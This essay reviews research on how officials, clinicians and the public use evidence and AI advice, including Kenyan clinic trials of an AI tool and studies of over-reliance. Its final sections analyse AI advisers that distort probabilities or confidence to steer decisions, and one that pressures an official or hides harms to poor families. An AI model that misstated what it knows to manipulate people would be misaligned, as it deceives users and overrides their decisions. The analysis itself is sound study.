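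Spohn and colleagues partly blame researchers. They used a language model to check nearly 16,000 research documents and found that about 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% mentioned political context. An official often can't find out from a study what a programme costs or whether the council will accept it.

The survey seems to contradict the record of the 30 cities, where the size of the effect made little difference to adoption. This may be because recommending a programme in a survey takes one click, while adopting it means finding someone to run it. The people who answered may also be unusual, since only 0.7% of the officials invited took part, and few of those who did were elected.

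Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that even in surveys, US government policymakers valued a programme only about 3.3% more when its impact was 10% larger. The researchers think one reason is that complex figures are hard to assess.

### How officials change their minds

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how much people change their beliefs after seeing a study's results. Their 400 participants came mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, and showed how sure they were by spreading probability over the possible answers. Then they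 saw two imaginary study results and estimated again.

A simple formula describes the change:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate).

Someone who ignores the study has a *k* of 0, and someone who replaces their view with the study's result has a *k* of 1. If an official expects a gain of 3 points and the study reports 5, a *k* of 0.5 takes her to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the ideal value:

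*k* = (variance of her old belief) ÷ (variance of her old belief + variance of the study result).

Variance measures uncertainty, so the less sure she was and the more precise the study is, the more she should change her view.

Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were surer of their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants changed their estimates more when a study's results beat their expectations than when they fell short. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, these habits would lead someone to expect a gain of 4.5 points, while an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1. The range that person considered plausible would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

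That is a fairly small error, and the data behind it are noisy. Only 55% of responses gave a *k* between 0 and 1, and the neglect of precision was statistically significant in just one of three main tests. Policymakers also were not significantly more biased than researchers, so bad reasoning by officials is a weak explanation for unused evidence.

Brazilian officials did well on a similar test. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 municipal officials, mainly mayors, the results of studies of early-childhood programmes. The officials gave up an average of about $36 worth of lottery tickets to see a result. They changed their estimates more when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change them at all. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured good news or results that confirmed their views. In a second experiment,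 telling mayors about the evidence on a much simpler policy made them more likely to adopt that policy.

### Local evidence and party loyalty

Officials often give a lot of weight to where evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2024) asked officials and development-bank staff to choose between imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment. Policymakers would accept a programme with an effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. They would choose a programme tested in another region over one tested in their own country only if its effect was 5.8 points larger. The local expert's recommendation therefore counted for about as much as the median effect of 36 real cash-transfer programmes, which the paper gives as 5.1 points.

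This preference can be reasonable, because a programme that works in one country may fail in another, and a local expert may know why. But researchers disagree about how well local experts predict results, so a five-point premium may be far too large. The preference also varies among officials. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred studies from places like their own. The Brazilian officials gave studies from developing countries no more weight than American ones, but none of the studies they saw came from Brazil.

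Politics can also affect how officials read evidence, though it does not always do so. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports that US state and local policymakers who were shown expert findings on three disputed policies moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in which strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. However, conservatives in that experiment found even strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing. In other experiments, politicians misread simple figures more often when the numbers favoured the side they opposed.

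In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found that US government officials have more accurate factual beliefs than the public but are just as divided by party over the facts.

### Disagreements about goals

Doctors and guideline writers mostly both want a healthier patient. But officials answer to voters who want different things, and a policy that serves one aim can harm another. Advice to a government is often correct only for a particular goal, which someone other than the official may have chosen.

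Vivalt and Coville asked participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Participants saw estimates of how the two programmes affected school attendance. When the estimated effect of cash transfers was larger, participants gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. But Vivalt and Coville point out that some participants may have cared about other outcomes. Someone worried mainly about hungry children could believe the attendance figures and still give all the money to school meals.

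Suppose a city tests a letter that threatens to fine people who don't pay their overdue property tax. With the old letter, 40% pay within three months, and with the new one, 50% do. One councillor votes against the new letter because she thinks threats don't make people pay. She is wrong about a fact, and the trial gives her a good reason to change her mind.

Another councillor accepts the result but also votes no. He expects some poor families to pay the tax and then fall behind on their rent, so he would rather offer them instalments, even if the city collects less. The city could find out how many families this would affect, and he might be wrong about the number, but no trial can determine how much revenue the city should give up to protect them. The letter is the correct choice if the goal is to collect as much as possible by the deadline, as the finance department assumed when it chose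 what to measure. His refusal is a warranted rejection because he has a different goal.

In practice the two kinds of objection are harder to separate. A councillor who dislikes the letter on principle may say that the trial was too small, because that sounds more objective. One way to find out which objection he holds is to ask what result would change his vote. If no result would, more data won't help, and the council should discuss the goal instead.

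Now suppose the council approves the letter, but a year later nobody has sent it. The tax clerk already agrees with the idea, but she needs time to do the work and a manager who expects it. When DellaVigna and colleagues contacted the cities, staff brought up the results of 15 trials and remembered 14 correctly, so forgetting was not the problem there. Rather than send the clerk a better argument, an AI adviser would do better to suggest adding the new wording to a tax bill the city already sends, or to ask her manager to make the letter a priority.

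An adviser can openly argue to the second councillor for collecting more tax, as any resident can. If it keeps pressing until he gives in, or hides the effect on poor families, it imposes its own goal on a decision that voters elected him to make. A developer who rewards the adviser for tax collected gives it no reason to treat this councillor differently from the one who misjudged the facts or the clerk who had no time, because the city collects less money in all three cases.

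## What happens when the adviser is an AI

An official reading a study has to guess whether it applies to her city, but an AI adviser can comment on her particular case within seconds. On some tasks, its judgement is now much better than a professional's. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) gives the figures behind the study in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

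The size of the system's lead depends on which doctors it is compared with. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. With either comparison, it matters a lot whether doctors follow the system's advice. By the coin-toss arithmetic, a physician who took the system's answer to half of the hard cases would be right about 60% of the time, about 23 points below the system alone. But the simulated cases leave out the pressure a doctor faces when other patients are waiting.

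### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested an AI advice tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or the officer had missed a diagnosis.

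Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit where the tool worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

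The panel rated 91.8% of the red-alert advice safe and appropriate, including 42.4% that it rated only mostly so. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 alerts reviewed, partly followed 57.3%, and did not follow 23.2%. Full compliance was rare, but clinicians at least partly followed 76.8% of the alerts.

The panel judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, far more than the share of alerts the clinicians ignored. Even if the panel faulted every refusal and every full acceptance, it must also have faulted at least 289 of the 573 partial responses. However, the panel worked from written records, so it could not take into account a good reason that a clinician had not written down, such as crackles in a child's chest.

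### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of the 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were about 8% higher with the tool. But after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds by 23% (odds ratio 0.77).

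The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians rather than 9,691 patients, which makes uneven groups more likely. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because sicker people go there, the raw totals mix that difference with the effect of the tool. The invented numbers below show how a tool that cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics can still look harmful overall.

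| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. The adjusted figure is the better guide but is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which matters a little because each group had only about a hundred failures. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A listener could easily miss that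 slightly more patients in the AI group had failures and that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

### Why better notes did not lead to a visible health gain

The experts also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Patients still did not recover more often, which seems odd.

Chance could hide a real benefit in this trial. With 94 failures in a group, the count will typically vary by about ten in either direction through luck, and the difference between two such groups will vary by about 14. A tool that prevented a fifth of all failures would produce a difference of only about 19. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference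 would take about 139,000 people. Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even perfect advice that clinicians always followed could help only about two in a hundred patients by this measure.

A better note may also not mean better care. The software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, and it could raise a red alert because vital signs were missing. Adding a blood pressure reading makes the note more complete but doesn't treat a cough. When the researchers looked at specific treatments, they found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the habit of prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than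 the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

Low adherence is another possible reason. Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect, but list several other explanations. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Clinicians who used the tool could pass on what they learned from it to colleagues in the same building. Much of what determines recovery happens outside the clinic, and some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. No group of clinicians had to follow the advice, so the trial cannot show how much full adherence would have helped.

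### What active deployment changed

Penda had just finished another study of the same tool, with results that looked better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult between late January and mid-April 2025. The 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits did not know which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

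These figures leave out the first month, when Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little else to encourage its use. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's final rating of some part of the visit was still red. At first, showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference to this share, which was 35–40% both for those who saw them and for those whose alerts the software recorded but did not show.

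Penda then began what it calls active deployment. In each clinic, a respected colleague explained how to use the tool well. Coaches contacted clinicians who were not acting on alerts, and managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and rank among their peers. Some were surprised by how low they ranked. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

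| Type of error | First month | During active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

Three of the four improved, but coaching may not be the only reason. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alerts and fixed a fault that had made the tool slow, and clinicians had time to get used to the tool. The margins of error for treatment in the two periods overlap. Nobody randomly assigned some clinicians to receive coaching, which would have shown how much of the improvement it caused.

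The left-in-red rate also measures compliance, and a clinician can lower it by changing the treatment or by writing a note that satisfies the software. Clinicians probably did both. The blinded physicians found fewer errors, so the gain was not just an artefact of the score. But they too were reading notes, and the notes had become longer. When Korom and colleagues had language models grade the same kind of records, the models found that treatment errors fell by about 20%, a larger drop than the physicians found. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians had been writing their notes for a language model.

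Acting on the advice made visits longer. The median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for the others. As in the later trial, the researchers could not show that patients recovered better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Despite their different headlines, both studies found better records and neither found a clear gain in health.

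One side result shows a risk of rewarding an adviser for outcomes. Of the patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The patients given inappropriate medicines may have left satisfied because they got the drug they came for. A developer who measured success by return visits or visits to rival clinics would reward an adviser for recommending needless antibiotics.

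The earlier study's authors work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County. OpenAI funded that study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The later trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors do hold stock options in Penda. The later trial used no extra incentives to promote the tool. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult that same month and may have kept some of what they learned.

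### Five reasons for an ignored alert

A single adherence rate can reflect very different problems. Korom and colleagues note that a clinician might end a visit with a red alert unresolved because she never saw it, didn't read it or chose not to act on it.

A clinician may never see the AI's advice. In 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get AI Consult's opinion. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they did this in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, although monthly use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. It attributes the low use to overconfidence, since a clinician who feels sure of her diagnosis has no reason to ask. Penda later made the tool run automatically, but some clinicians still typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen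 died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The investigators could not tell whether anyone had seen the alerts.

She may see the advice but not understand what she is being advised to do. One clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to treatment. Or she may understand the advice but not believe it, perhaps because of earlier false alarms.

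Sometimes a clinician believes the AI's advice and still doesn't follow it. When Penda tested alerts that appeared only as the patient left the room, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. The problem was the timing of the alerts, and stronger evidence would not have made the conversation easier.

A clinician may be right to reject an AI's advice. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Others asked for advice that took account of which drugs were available locally. Even a recommendation that matches a textbook is poor advice for a clinic if nobody nearby can supply the drug.

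### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Doctors leave good AI advice unused in Nairobi's busy clinics, and also when they have nothing else to do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American physicians to write plans for cases based on real questions to specialists. Each physician did some cases without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and plans lost points for recommending harmful actions or leaving out needed ones.

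Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than leading AI models on their own. In the cases where they used the model, they had only 1.8 exchanges with it on average, and they left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model did in those chats, which means they knew things that its answers had left out.

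Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Wu and colleagues warn that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not think the question covered. A physician who writes a short plan would lose points even if she would have done these things in practice.

Earlier trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. In a second, physicians made better decisions about care with GPT-4 but took longer. In a third, from 2026, physicians did better with AI whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

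The pattern extends beyond medicine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) discusses a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a demanding comparison because a team can fall short even when the AI improves people's accuracy. In one task, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the team was still four points less accurate than the AI alone. In the coin-toss model, this result corresponds to people following the AI 78% of the time.

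### Judges and caseworkers

Courts and welfare agencies also use algorithms to advise people who have the final say. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

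A court that banned overrides would gain from the first group and lose the knowledge of the second. It would also lose a safeguard against software faults. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which to investigate. For a time, the software displayed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had other information about the families and could notice when a score didn't fit it.

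### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

One popular explanation for this is that people distrust machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this idea in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants bet on either an algorithm or a human to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do given their applications. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't watched it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

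Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise their estimates. People moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

These findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm fail, and many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also happy to rely on an algorithm until they saw it fail. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made the experts less accurate. So an AI adviser usually has to overcome the person's own opinion, just as a human adviser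 would.

People can trust an AI more than a human and still not do what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

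The chatbot may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people. It endorsed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, however, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. People also rated advisers as less manipulative the more those advisers seemed to agree with them, so such ratings are a poor test of an adviser's honesty.

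### Members of the public

Many people now consult an AI before seeing a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

AI advice on that decision is less impressive than the diagnoses in Microsoft's test. *CARE-Bench* also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such figures partly reflect how researchers set up the test. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel's review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), found that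 language models chose the right level of care 57.8–76.0% of the time and laypeople 47.3–62.4%, though most of the studies it covered predate the current models. When the model's lead is this small, persuading people to follow it achieves much less, and those with good judgement may do better to ignore it.

A layperson can also miss out on good advice in more ways than a clinician can. She has to know which symptoms to mention, and a chatbot can give her accurate medical facts without making clear whether she should go to hospital tonight. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that people used the technology to gather and analyse information, but saw putting everything together and deciding as their own job.

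Many people say they do follow AI advice on everyday problems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Among those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. But 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies said the same, so some people may say yes even if they did little. The advice also did not improve long-run well-being compared with talking about hobbies, which suggests that an adviser can have a high adherence rate without helping its users much.

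### Following wrong advice

People also follow AI advice that they should have rejected. This over-reliance can occur in the same clinics that neglect good advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 records from the 2024 version of AI Consult. The tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians' general reluctance to take advice therefore did not protect patients from the bad advice.

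A physician who checks everything an AI recommends can still miss something important that it left out, such as a necessary test. Wu and colleagues found that following AI recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of their cases, depending on the model, and that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been worse, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

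*Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. But wrong answers can also come with good-looking reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

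The physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. This gives a *d′* of about 0.74, compared with 0.43 for the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, so the physicians were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. They were also much more willing to change their minds.

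Whether physicians followed the AI's advice depended heavily on its citations. They adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time when they thought a source supported it, compared with 92.0% when they thought none did. In 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one.

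These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians who already found an answer convincing might have judged its sources more generously. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning physicians to see the same answers with or without citations. If the citations do cause physicians to switch, a developer who rewards an AI when people accept its advice would be rewarding it for finding sources that look supportive, whether or not the answer is right.

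## When the best results come from distorted advice

When a developer rewards an AI adviser for results rather than for having its advice accepted, the adviser does best by disclosing what it knows, provided that the person wants the outcome being rewarded, trusts the adviser, and interprets its statements correctly. With full information, she could make any decision that a distorted statement would lead her to, or a better one.

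Suppose the clinician and the developer agree that the benefit of treating a bacterial infection is, as before, ten times the harm of a useless antibiotic. Prescribing is then worthwhile if the chance of a bacterial infection is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The system estimates the chance at 5%, but the developer has it display 1% to make sure nobody prescribes. The clinician has also heard crackles in the child's chest, which the system's estimate doesn't include and which are four times as common in bacterial infections as in viral ones. If she had seen 5%, the crackles would have raised the chance to 17%, and she would rightly have prescribed. Because she sees 1%, they raise it only to 4%, and she sends the child home without the antibiotic.

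If any of the three conditions fails, an adviser can sometimes get better results by stating something other than what it knows. Compensation means distorting advice to offset how the adviser expects the recipient to misread or discount it.

### When people misread probabilities

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study an algorithm that recommends a number between 0 and 1 to a person they call the judge, who makes the final decision. The algorithm is meant to bring that decision as close as possible to the ideal one. Honest recommendations may not achieve this, because people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

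They describe this habit with a function that is "linear in log odds". A probability of 0.8, for example, means odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If the algorithm states *n* and the judge acts as if the figure were *y*, then

log(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = log *δ* + *γ* × log(*n* ÷ (1 − *n*)).

The judge raises the stated odds to the power *γ* and multiplies the result by *δ*. The curvature, *γ*, measures how fully she responds to differences between probabilities. When it is below 1, she pulls every stated probability towards the middle. The multiplier, *δ*, shifts all her decisions up or down.

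Xu and Dean's example is a loan manager with *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1, who in effect takes the square root of the odds he is given. The algorithm estimates that an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, which is odds of 4. If it reports that estimate, the manager acts on odds of √4 = 2, a probability of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, so he will turn down some applicants who would have been profitable. To make him act on odds of 4, the algorithm has to report odds of 4² = 16, a probability of 16 ÷ 17, or 0.94.

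The manager now makes the right decision because of a false number. An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This one no longer is, because only 80% of the applicants it rates at 94% will repay. The distortion is larger at the extremes. The algorithm would have to report a 5% risk of default as less than 0.3% for the same manager to treat it as 5%.

Compensation also depends on knowing the person well. If the manager's true curvature is 0.8 instead of 0.5, he acts on 0.75 when given the honest figure, which is slightly too cautious. When given the compensated figure, he acts on 0.90, an error about twice as large in the other direction. A colleague who took the compensated figure literally would be even further off.

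However, an algorithm may not need to experiment on people to learn how they respond. Xu and Dean prove that it can work out a judge's *γ* and *δ* from a period in which it gave only honest recommendations, provided the cases vary enough and include two that look the same to the judge but received different recommendations. Such pairs arise easily when the algorithm uses more information than the judge does. A developer could therefore run an honest system for a year and use the records to build one that compensates for how the judge responds.

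The same formula can describe distrust. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who trusts an AI too little as shrinking the AI's log-odds towards zero, and one who trusts it too much as amplifying them. Training on results would then reward an adviser for overstating its findings to the first person and understating them to the second.

In Xu and Dean's other example, a judge decides whether to release defendants before trial, using only their gender and an algorithm's recommendation. Given the same recommendation, she is more lenient to women. Suppose a man and a woman should both receive a decision of 0.4, on a scale where higher is more favourable. The algorithm has to recommend 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man to get the judge to treat them equally.

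The judge in Xu and Dean's model need not be prejudiced. She may know that women are more likely to turn up for trial, which one older study found. The model assumes that the algorithm has all her information, so correcting her can only help. If she has noticed something about a defendant that the algorithm missed, the correction would cancel out that knowledge along with her bias.

### When the judge catches on

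All of this works only while the judge keeps responding in the same way. A loan manager who learns that 0.94 means 0.8 can translate it back. The algorithm has the same objective as he does, so no information is lost, but he will probably go back to treating 0.8 as 0.67.

A judge who wants a different outcome has a reason to counteract distorted advice. Xu and Dean consider one who reads probabilities correctly but wants more favourable decisions for some people than the algorithm's designer does. Suppose she doubles the odds for them, and the true figure for one defendant is 0.5. If the algorithm states 0.5, she acts on 0.67. The algorithm therefore states 0.33, which she turns into 0.5. Once she realises this, she multiplies the stated odds by four to reach 0.67 again. The algorithm lowers its figure to 0.2 and, after her next correction, to 0.11. After ten such adjustments it states 0.1%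 for someone whose true figure is 50%. Almost every defendant gets a number close to zero, and the numbers stop being useful to anyone.

If both sides foresee this escalation, they skip it, but they still can't communicate precisely. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in 1982 as a game of "cheap talk", in which an informed party can say anything without penalty and the listener knows what that party wants. If each statement matched exactly one true figure, the judge would work out the figure and choose the decision she prefers. The algorithm would then do better by shading its statement, so she could no longer take it at face value. Xu and Dean show that the algorithm can credibly report only intervals, such as "this defendant is somewhere between 0.7 and 1".

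A simple example shows how much detail is lost. Suppose true figures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the algorithm is designed to get a decision equal to the true figure, and the judge wants one that is 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wants. The most informative arrangement has just two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". If the judge hears the first, she expects a true figure of 0.35 on average and chooses 0.45. If she hears the second, she expects 0.85 and chooses 0.95. These decisions are equally far from a true figure of 0.7, so sending the wrong message about a defendant would never bring the decision closer to the true figure. If the judge wanted decisions 0.25 higher, she would learn nothing from the algorithm, because even two messages would be too many.

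The two sides can use more intervals when their aims are closer. An adviser known to have its own agenda loses most of its ability to inform users, even when it knows far more than they do, so its developer has a practical reason to care about what users want.

Experiments suggest that this problem also arises with actual language models. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses a two-period game about delegating work to an AI that reports its own confidence, and finds that truthful reports are not an equilibrium. A current model distorted its confidence at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction. This eliminated most of the potential gains from delegation, mainly because the reports lost information that even a sophisticated user could not recover. The model distorted its reports even when the researchers gave it calibrated beliefs, so teaching a system to estimate its confidence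 accurately is not enough if it has an incentive to report something else.

### Advice that people will only partly follow

People who interpret advice correctly may still follow only some of it. In the coin-toss model, this does not change what an adviser should recommend for a single decision. The person takes either the recommended action or her usual one, so the best action is also the best recommendation, whether she follows it 10% or 90% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this holds for a series of unrelated decisions, such as treating one patient after another, but can fail when one decision affects the next.

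Suppose a clinic's usual treatment for some condition cures 70% of patients, and a newer treatment that takes a single visit cures 80%. An intensive treatment cures 90% if the clinician adjusts the dose at a second visit. If she falls back on her usual practice and leaves the dose alone, it cures only 30%. At each visit she follows the recommendation with probability *a*, independently of what she did before. Recommending the intensive treatment then cures

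*a* × (90*a* + 30(1 − *a*)) + 70(1 − *a*)

out of 100 patients, while recommending the single visit cures 80*a* + 70(1 − *a*).

| Chance of following each recommendation | Cured if the system recommends the intensive treatment | Cured if it recommends the single visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| 80% | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| 90% | 82.6 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The intensive treatment is the best decision for anyone who can carry it through, but recommending it is the best advice only if the clinician follows more than about 83% of recommendations. If the clinician follows 50% of them, recommending it does more harm than giving no advice.

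An average adherence rate isn't enough to choose between the two recommendations. Suppose instead that half of the clinicians follow the whole plan and half ignore it. Adherence is again 50%, but recommending the intensive treatment now cures 80 patients out of 100, compared with 75 for the single visit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when people either follow a plan throughout or not at all, it is always best to recommend the best plan. So before simplifying a recommendation, a developer should find out whether people abandon it partway through.

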